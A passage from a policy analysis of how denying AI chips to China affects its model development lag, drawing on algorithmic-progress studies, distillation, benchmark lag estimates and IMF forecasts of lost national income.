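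New information from Anthropic suggests that the slower estimates are out of date. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. If they also overestimated the compute used to train other companies' recent models, they have credited compute with progress that came from algorithms.

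Chinese companies could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed performs about 400 trillion operations a second, so about 32,000 of them could finish the run in three months. That is roughly 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power, and slightly less than Tencent rented in a single deal in Japan. The run would take about 95,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips the same three months, at the 135 trillion operations a second per chip that one large training run achieved.

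On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" may not include Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, which could have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Even so, a shortage of chips for the final training run can't fully explain why Chinese developers trail the Anthropic models trained with less compute than that. They also need Anthropic's algorithms, or the means to find equally good ones.

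### Who gets the gains

The calculations so far assume that both sides get the same improvement in efficiency, but Gundlach and colleagues found that developers with more compute often gain more. They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved little. Together with published estimates for innovations they didn't test, the savings came to less than 100-fold for small models, whereas an earlier study found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

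Much of the difference came from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In experiments, it needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, an early Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the results for large models depend on a very long extrapolation.

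Better algorithms help smaller training runs less, but this disadvantage is small for a state that trains models near the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from better algorithms at about 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold for runs of about 10^22. Between those points, a developer with a tenth of the compute gains roughly 2.3 times less. Spread over the 11 years of the study, that would widen a tenfold gap by about 8% a year. The effect is much more serious for universities and small countries, whose models may be thousands of times smaller than the leader's.

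Scale also affects how much a state can gain from better algorithms if its compute stops growing. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that companies usually measure efficiency while increasing their training compute, which inflates the result. In one hypothetical example, a new model seems about three times as efficient as the old one, but the new algorithms would reduce the compute needed only 2.5-fold at the old scale. Davidson thinks the error is small when companies measure every few months. The error would accumulate over several years without new chips, so the fixed-compute lags in the table are probably somewhat too short.

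Secrecy can widen the gap more quickly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements common to all developers reduced the compute needed for a given test score 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. But some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as compute-efficient as the least efficient tenth.

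These differences mainly concern small models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to it. They estimate that DeepSeek, despite its reputation for efficiency, was only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers they used as a baseline.

Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress at the frontier, which seems to contradict this. One reason is that the data in *Secret Sauce* end in March 2025. The study also relies on estimates of compute that companies have never confirmed. It estimates that the compute behind the best model rose almost 5,000-fold, and it lists Llama 2 as the best early model and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the best late one. If Llama 2 was the starting point, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27 operations, at least 40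 times as many as most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The study also finds GPT-4.5 unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, as it would if it overestimated the model's compute. Kaplan knows how much compute Anthropic used, so his account is better evidence on the last two years, though only for Anthropic.

If algorithms matter as much as Kaplan thinks, it also matters whether they spread. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that leading developers had largely stopped publishing their methods, so these spread mainly through leaks, job changes and independent discovery. Companies still guard them closely. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that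 the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

The lag formula can include this advantage. If each new algorithm reaches the excluded state six months after the leader starts using it, and efficiency rises sixfold a year, the leader's algorithms are about 2.4 times as efficient as the state's. A tenfold gap in chips then becomes a 24-fold gap in effective compute, and with 15-fold annual growth the lag increases from 10 months to 14. Those four extra months count towards the exclusion penalty only if the state would have got the algorithms sooner with more chips.

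### Whether developers with few chips can invent their way out

A state that can't copy the leader's algorithms may be able to invent its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into the published experiments behind each one. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight much older chips. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

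The compute used to develop each innovation is rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. That would be a problem for a university, but a company like ByteDance or Alibaba could run many such projects at once.

These numbers cover only successful experiments, though. Researchers also have to try many ideas that fail and check that the successful ones still work in a large model, often in later studies that Barnett didn't count. His list also leaves out any discoveries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published. It is good evidence that a chip shortage doesn't rule out important discoveries, but much weaker evidence of how often a developer with few chips will make them.

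Spending at the leading companies suggests that experiments take far more compute than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking most of the rest, and report similar proportions at Chinese companies. At that ratio, a developer that spends 10^26 operations on a final run needs 10^27 for all its research. That would take about 80,000 H100s a year, or 700 million chip-hours, which is more than twice what Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk allowed for all training in China in a year. His figure probably leaves out many experiments, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of chips hurts Chinese developers most in research.

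Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how researchers and compute combine:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, a developer with the same amount of labour as the leader but a tenth of the research compute progresses 35% as fast. It would need 6.6 times as much labour to keep up. If the leader's efficiency rises sixfold a year, the other developer's rises about 1.9-fold from its own discoveries, so it depends heavily on learning from others. But the model's exponents are assumptions, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the evidence on whether researchers can substitute for compute as inconclusive.

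Hiring more researchers may also do less to make up for a lack of chips as AI takes over research work, because AI researchers run on chips. If AI did all the work, a developer with a tenth of the compute would also have a tenth of the labour, and under the same model it would progress a tenth as fast. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI's growing role in research to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger.

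Scarcity encourages developers to look for more efficient methods, as Barnett points out, but a discovery narrows the gap only if the leader can't use it. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and an American company that adopts one can apply it to a much larger stock of chips. Chinese developers thus share their improvements with the leader, which keeps many of its own secret. They could stop publishing, but they would then lose the help of outside engineers who test and improve their work.

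### Whether everyone catches up in the end

Even if the leader always has more effective compute, the extra compute may eventually stop mattering. A program that reads handwritten digits with 99% accuracy has little room to improve, so a smaller developer can nearly match the leader. MIT researchers extended this idea to language models in a paper on "meek" models, whose developers spend a fixed amount on compute while the leader's spending grows exponentially. They showed that the meek models catch up in the long run on common measures, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

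*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes the original researchers, shows that the result depends on the measure. The gap always shrinks to nothing on a measure with an upper limit, but on one without a limit it disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is training compute. Hardly any measure grows that slowly, since going from 10^24 operations to 10^48 would raise log log C by only 0.7.

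The same models can look as if they are converging or staying apart. By Fogelson and colleagues' estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a leader with ten times as much makes about 30% fewer errors:

| | Excluded state's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference in accuracy | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | 7% | 3 percentage points | 1.4 |
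| After both improve tenfold | 1% | 0.7% | 0.3 percentage points | 1.4 |

The difference has almost disappeared when a model checks invoices and a person reviews its mistakes. But when an agent has to complete hundreds of steps without an error, the leader's agent can still work about 1.4 times as long before making one. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point with two software engineers. One wants a model that does a few hours' work accurately and will eventually be satisfied with a cheap one. The other wants to delegate ever longer projects and will keep paying for the best model.

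Catching up in the long run therefore reduces the loss much more for routine work, where a model can be good enough, than for research or military competition. Pilz and colleagues add that even a slight lead can be very valuable where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading. The mathematics also doesn't determine when the gap will become small. It is already small for some tasks, but a government weighing the loss of chips over the next five years can't count on it becoming small for the rest in that time.

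### What distillation adds

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model without knowing how its owner trained it. The developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, many questions or tasks and collects its answers. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to imitate the rest. The student learns from worked solutions that the teacher's owner may have used a great deal of compute to find through long trial and error, while the developer pays only for the answers and its own training.

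The student learns the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of tasks in the data, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems step by step. Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's weights or the algorithms that produced them. It also doesn't give the developer any more chips to run the student, so it does little about a shortage of computing power for inference.

Distillation also requires access to the teacher model, so a company has to wait until the leader releases it. The leader can slow the company down by blocking accounts or by keeping its best models for internal use. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, partly because they would have weaker models to distil. A developer that relied on distillation alone could follow closely behind the leader but would have trouble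 overtaking it.

Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters reported in November that, according to one US official, Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. All three were anonymous, and none gave a figure for how much distillation contributed.

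The studies of algorithmic progress can't settle the question. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train their teachers. Mertens and colleagues included them but counted the use of a teacher as part of a company's own technology. A Chinese model that learned from Claude would therefore look like evidence of efficient Chinese engineering. The same problem may affect Anthropic's figures. Nesov suggests that one of its mid-sized models may have learned partly from the larger Mythos, in which case the smaller model's training compute understates the compute needed to produce it.

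Distillation can shorten the lag considerably. If it let a state reach a given capability with a third of the compute, a tenfold compute gap would shrink to 3.3-fold, and the lag at 15-fold annual growth would fall from 10 months to about 5. But a Chinese company could distil American models with or without American chips. If distillation cuts its compute needs to a third in both cases, it doesn't change the ratio between the company's effective compute with chips and without them, so the delay from losing the chips stays the same.

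Distillation shrinks the delay only if it helps more when chips are scarce. That is plausible for a company so close behind the leader that it is mostly waiting for the next model to copy. More chips would gain it little time, because its lag would depend mainly on when the leader releases new models. If a coalition withheld its models as well as its chips, the company could no longer copy them, and the chip shortage would again determine how far behind it fell.

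## How many months behind the excluded state's models fall

On most tests, the Chinese models of 2026 are about four to eight months behind the best American ones. That lag includes delays China would have had even with free access to chips.

### Two ways to count the months

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Two methods convert such scores into months. Date matching counts the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does now. The other method divides today's difference in scores by the frontier's yearly gain, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024.

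Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. American models first clearly passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so date matching gives a lag of five months. The best American model on 20 April, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, which is 6.1 points higher. At 14 points a year, that is also a lag of about five months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The score-based lag jumped to six and a half months, while the date-matched lag hardly changed.

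The lag in months that the score method gives also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in early November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The frontier had gained almost 15 points in under seven months, nearly twice the earlier pace. An eight-point gap equals seven months of progress at the old pace but less than four at the new one. If progress keeps accelerating, a country could stay the same number of months behind while its models fall further behind in capability.

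### The latest measurements

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four months to 14, with the longest in May 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind closed ones on average from January to late May 2026. This is a fair guide to China's lag because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The estimate counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average score gap was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the same data support estimates from four to seven months.

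CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each task a difficulty, then estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures:

odds of solving a task = e^(capability − difficulty).

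CAISI weighted the five subjects equally and found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model CAISI tested, had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

The choice of benchmarks changed the estimated lag by six months. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were private, so developers could not easily have trained for those two. On PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were 97% and 100%. The private tests are probably a better guide to how the models perform on new work, although outsiders can't check them.

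Results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, were even more mixed. It beat every American model in a front-end coding test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted its launch with earlier estimates of a six-to-12-month lag, and Liu's *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) described fears in Silicon Valley that the gap had shrunk to weeks. But K3 solved only about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. K3 also beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

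In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He noted that K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. K3 therefore looks like steady progress at a roughly constant distance rather than a sudden catch-up.

K3 did much worse in cybersecurity. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate test with 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The two institutes did not convert these results into months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*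 reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on cybersecurity in October and was six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

| Source | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
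| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and closed models | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

All of these lags compare released models, or those with enough public test results. American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. Chinese developers may do so too, but they have less to gain from it while they are trying to win customers from the leaders. The gap between what the two countries' developers have built is therefore probably larger than the measured lags. This matters less to an ordinary business, which can use only released models, than to a government or an AI company's own researchers, who may have access to unreleased ones.

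### The delays reported in November 2026

Until recently, there was little evidence on how losing chips affects release dates. On 26 November, a week after the US rule on rented chips took effect, Reuters reported on the plans of two leading Chinese developers. According to The Business Times' version of the report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter said the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that K3's successor would then arrive in mid-2027.

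The condition matters because the rule requires licences for rentals but does not ban them, and some applications may succeed. Two weeks before the rule took effect, Moonshot was also reportedly looking for other suppliers of Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Twelve months is therefore an estimate for a complete cut-off, so it is more relevant to a coalition than to current US policy.

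The sources are anonymous, and it is hard to tell which way they might be biased. A Chinese company that wants the rule relaxed could exaggerate the damage, but Moonshot also had a reason to play it down, because it was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong.

Moonshot's estimate is plausible if the company depends heavily on rented chips. If the only effect is that the same training and experiments take twice as long, the company would have lost half its computing power. If instead K4 doesn't reach the capability it would have had in January until July, the lag formula gives a loss of about three-quarters, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year. By ChinaTalk's numbers, China as a whole would lose 36% of its computing power if all remote access ended, which would add only about two months to its lag.

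A longer interval between releases also increases the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. A date-matched lag grows by a month every month until the next release. Lengthening the interval from six months to 12 adds three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before a new model appears. China's national lag would grow less if other Chinese companies released strong models in the meantime.

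Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, which a Reuters source blamed partly on safeguards against distillation. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new limits on computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Only this possible further delay is evidence about chips, because the delay up to late November is mainly evidence about distillation.

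Z.ai and Moonshot are both trying to adapt. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building on a model with 750 billion weights. It says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. These substitutes may limit the delays, though a developer gains less from distilling a weaker model.

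### A strong model without the chips to serve it

A shortage of computing power can also keep a company from serving its customers, a loss that the capability lag doesn't measure. By most measures, Moonshot's K3 was only a few months behind, but people in China and elsewhere who wanted to pay for it had to wait. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions on 20 July, four days after launching K3, its strongest model, because demand had outgrown its computing power.

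K3's size makes the shortage worse. Stored at one byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. One copy can serve many users, but each additional copy needs another set of chips.

A shortage after a popular launch doesn't prove that export controls are to blame. OpenAI paused new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in November 2023, although it could buy any chip it wanted. But an American company can respond to a shortage by ordering more chips, while Moonshot has to look for ways around the controls. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 B300 servers in China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Even if they are genuine, 32 servers provide only about 640 H100 equivalents, far less than a frontier training run requires.

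A lab short of chips can also release its model's weights so that companies with more chips can run it. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Moonshot was negotiating in August with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer K3 on their clouds. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue, which would leave the American companies at least 70%. Users who can't send their data to a foreign cloud would still depend on chips in China.

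### How much of the lag comes from chips

China's lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to between four and eight in 2026, while the United States tightened its export controls. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This is evidence that export controls alone don't determine the lag, though they may still affect it.

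The controls' effect is hard to measure by comparing the lag before and after they took effect. Epoch AI's data on the lag begin in 2023, after the first controls, so there is no earlier period to compare. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded that year, and new companies would have narrowed the gap as they gained experience. Chinese companies also kept using chips they already had and rented newer ones abroad. American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time as the November 2026 rule, so if the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to separate the two causes.

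Comparing Chinese companies with and without foreign chips doesn't show how far behind a complete ban would leave them either. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of K3, according to Cornelißen. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, possibly for training. K3 therefore shows what a Chinese company can do when controls leak, but is weak evidence of how it would manage under a complete ban. China Telecom trained Xing4.1 on Huawei chips alone, but companies that rent chips abroad also tend to have more money and more experienced researchers, so their models may be better partly for those reasons.

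Access to chips is not enough to keep a company near the frontier. European companies can buy Nvidia's chips, but Mistral Medium 3, which the leading French developer released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's ECI. DeepSeek's R1, released that January, scored 139.3.

Money is probably the most important rival explanation. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in the latest count by Stanford's AI Index. China's leading AI companies also earn far less than their American rivals, though partly because they lack chips. A shortage of talent is a less convincing explanation for the whole lag. Caixin Global notes that China leads in AI publications and produced 41% of the top papers. It may still lack people with experience of the largest training runs, since only a few companies have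 done them.

Training data also matter, and the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that answers from American models are a valuable source. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, though Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a developer that copied their answers would get few good examples of that work. Distillation could explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at front-end coding, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

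The lag formula gives a rough estimate of what the compute gap alone would produce. Measured lags look back at when the leader had the excluded state's present capability, so the relevant growth rate is the leader's. With seven times as much computing power in the United States as in China, and 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, the predicted lag is

ln 7 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years, or about nine months.

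Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces the ratio to about five to one and the lag to seven months. Both results are close to CAISI's eight months and a little above most of the other measurements. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the speed of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. Published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At a ratio of seven to one, the predicted lag is 12 months with the lowest estimate and five months with the highest.

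The formula is less accurate for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. That 16-fold gap predicts a lag of about 12 months, but Kimi was only seven months behind when it came out in November 2025. To explain the difference, Moonshot would have needed to get about 3.5 times as much capability from each operation. Distillation and better algorithms could account for much of that, as could Kimi doing better on benchmarks than in practice. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 may also be too high. How well a developer uses its compute matters a great deal, since xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, more than 100 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking, and scored only about two points higher.

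The next table separates the effect of chip denial from that of China's smaller budgets, which none of these predictions does. It applies the formula to the earlier estimates of how much new computing power China loses, again assuming 15-fold annual growth.

| China's purchases with access | Lag added by denial, 4% smuggled | Lag added by denial, no leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 5 months | 9 months |
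| 13% of Nvidia's planned output | 2 months | 6.5 months |
| Enough to reach a tenth of US supply | Less than 1 month | 5 months |

The middle column is closer to China's experience so far, though renting chips abroad would make its numbers smaller. The lower two rows are more plausible than the first because Chinese AI companies earn so little. Losing access to the chips has therefore probably added no more than two or three months to the lag, and most of the rest comes from having less money and starting later.

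A coalition that closed every route could eventually cause a much longer delay. If the American advantage in total computing power rose from 7:1 to 20:1 over two years, as in the earlier projection, the predicted lag would grow from nine months to 13. Blocking distillation as well would add about five months, if distillation saves as much compute as assumed earlier.

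## From lost chips to lost national income

When a shortage of chips delays a country's AI models, it also delays the income those models would have brought. Estimating that loss requires a forecast of how much AI will add to the country's output. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast this for every region of the world and modelled a scenario in which some regions have limited access to AI.

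### How the IMF's model works

The forecast starts with total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Cerutti and colleagues took earlier simulations for the United Kingdom, in which AI raises productivity by 1.3% to 3.4% over ten years, and scaled them to each region:

productivity gain = UK gain × (exposure × preparedness in the region) ÷ (exposure × preparedness in the UK) × access.

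Exposure is the share of workers in occupations whose overlap with what AI can do is above the median. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access covers chips, data centres, data and international partnerships, and a value of 1 means access is unrestricted.

China scores 0.64 for preparedness and the United States 0.77. Exposure, weighted by each industry's share of GDP, is about 0.41 in China and 0.66 in the United States. Multiplying preparedness by exposure gives China a productivity gain about half as large as the American one.

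Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy with eight regions that trade with one another. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so companies add capital and output rises by more than productivity does. With full access everywhere, world output rises over ten years by a total of nearly 4% in the high case and 1.3% in the low case.

| Region | Output gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
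|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia (without China), and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly higher American gains, 5.6% and 1.9%, but Cerutti and colleagues use 5.4% in their own later summary.

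China comes near the middle because it is well prepared but has many factory workers, whose jobs overlap less with what AI can do. Treating those jobs as less exposed may lead the model to understate China's gain, since Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that robots and other machines could benefit from AI by more than a count of exposed jobs suggests. If so, the model also understates what China would lose without chips.

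Economists' estimates of AI's benefits differ by much more than the high and low cases do. Cerutti and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, and a median estimate of 6.8% by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose range extends to 12.4%. They disagree mostly about what share of tasks companies will find it profitable to hand to AI. Acemoglu assumes less than 5%, and Aghion and Bunel assume 30%.

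### What happens when access is limited

In the "Limited AI Access" scenario, Cerutti and colleagues cut access from 1 to 0.5 for low-income countries and for all emerging economies except China. Advanced economies and China keep full access. The scenario uses the high case for AI's benefits.

Halving access halves the productivity gain in the restricted countries. After ten years, their output is about 1 percentage point lower on average than with full access, so they lose roughly a third of the 2.7% to 3.2% they would have gained. The loss is somewhat larger in emerging economies than in low-income ones, because they are more exposed to AI and better prepared to use it. Output in China and the advanced economies hardly changes. The ratio of the American gain to that of low-income countries rises from two to more than three.

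The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Cerutti and colleagues did not measure what happens to a country's productivity when it loses chips, and their access variable does not separate chips from data or partnerships. The scenario therefore shows what a large loss of access would cost, but not whether denying chips would cause such a loss.

It also doesn't estimate China's loss, since China keeps full access. If China's access also fell to 0.5 and it lost the same third of its gain, its output would be about 1.2% lower after ten years. For an economy of $20 trillion, roughly the size of China's, that is about $230 billion a year.

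Losing half its access to AI would hurt a country much more than the delays estimated so far. If AI's benefits build up evenly, a country with half the access would have, after ten years, the benefits it would otherwise have had after five. A nine-month delay would leave it with 92.5% of the benefits after ten years, equivalent to an access value of about 0.93.

### What a nine-month delay costs

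A gain of 3.5% over ten years is about 0.35% a year. If denial delays the gain by nine months, output is always nine months behind where it would have been:

loss of output = AI's annual contribution × delay in years ≈ 0.35% × 0.75 ≈ 0.26%.

With an annual contribution of 0.3%, the loss is 0.23%. A reasonable round figure is 0.25% of output, or $50 billion a year for an economy of $20 trillion. The country loses this amount every year while the delay lasts, but the loss doesn't compound, because the economy grows as fast as it would have with access.

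The longest delay in the earlier estimates, which assumed a leak-proof ban and strong Chinese demand, is nine months. Being denied chips has probably added two or three months to China's lag so far, which would cost only $12 billion to $18 billion a year.

AI's contribution could be much larger than the IMF's high case. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF exercise whose participants assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate is almost three times the IMF's high case for the United States, and would imply about 1% a year for China. A contribution of 3% a year would require AI to transform the economy.

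A delay to the best models also doesn't hold up all the gains from AI, because part of each year's gain comes from companies that are only starting to use older models. A firm that needs two years to reorganise its customer service around an older model loses nothing when the newest one is late. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that only a quarter of AI's annual contribution depends on having frontier models on time.

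| AI's annual contribution to output | Annual loss from a nine-month delay, all uses | Only uses that need frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (IMF low case for China) | $18 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.35% (IMF high case for China) | $53 billion | $13 billion |
| 1% | $150 billion | $38 billion |
| 3% | $450 billion | $113 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100, mostly because it is uncertain how much AI will add to output. A government can treat the same delay as a minor cost if it expects AI to be an ordinary technology, but not if it expects AI to transform the economy.

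The evidence on adoption supports the lower numbers, at least for the next few years. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that institutions and organisations are the main obstacle to turning AI's abilities into economic gains, and that regulation, managers' caution and lack of trust slow companies down. They also point out that the IMF's 2025 model omits these frictions. If frictions delay adoption by several years in every country, a few months' delay in AI models matters less.

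These losses include some of the same missing output as the $31 billion that buyers lose in the earlier black-market example, so the two can't be added together. Neither figure includes all the profit from selling AI abroad. Barhoumi and colleagues expect that profit to go disproportionately to countries with large AI companies. A developer that lacks the chips to serve foreign customers must give up much of that income, as Moonshot reportedly offered to do with K3.

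### Open models, older chips and foreign services

A business can benefit from AI without the best model or the newest chip. Open-weight models are the most important substitute, because a company can download one and run it on suitable hardware it already has. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China has responded to export controls by spreading cheap open-weight models that are close to the frontier. If most of AI's value comes from wide use, this strategy could preserve much of it. But the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so they may fall further behind the frontier if Chinese developers lose access to chips.

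Older chips help less than a simple count of them would imply. Liang reported in July, in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026), that China was short of advanced computing power while some of its weaker chips sat underused. Liang blamed incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between what data centres offered and what customers needed. A data-centre executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) made the same point in November: "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." Better software and scheduling could put some of the idle chips to use and reduce the loss. By then, China's other ways of getting Nvidia chips were shrinking. Downing reported that rented computing abroad and Nvidia cards that comply with US rules were both in short supply, and that Nvidia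 had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners.

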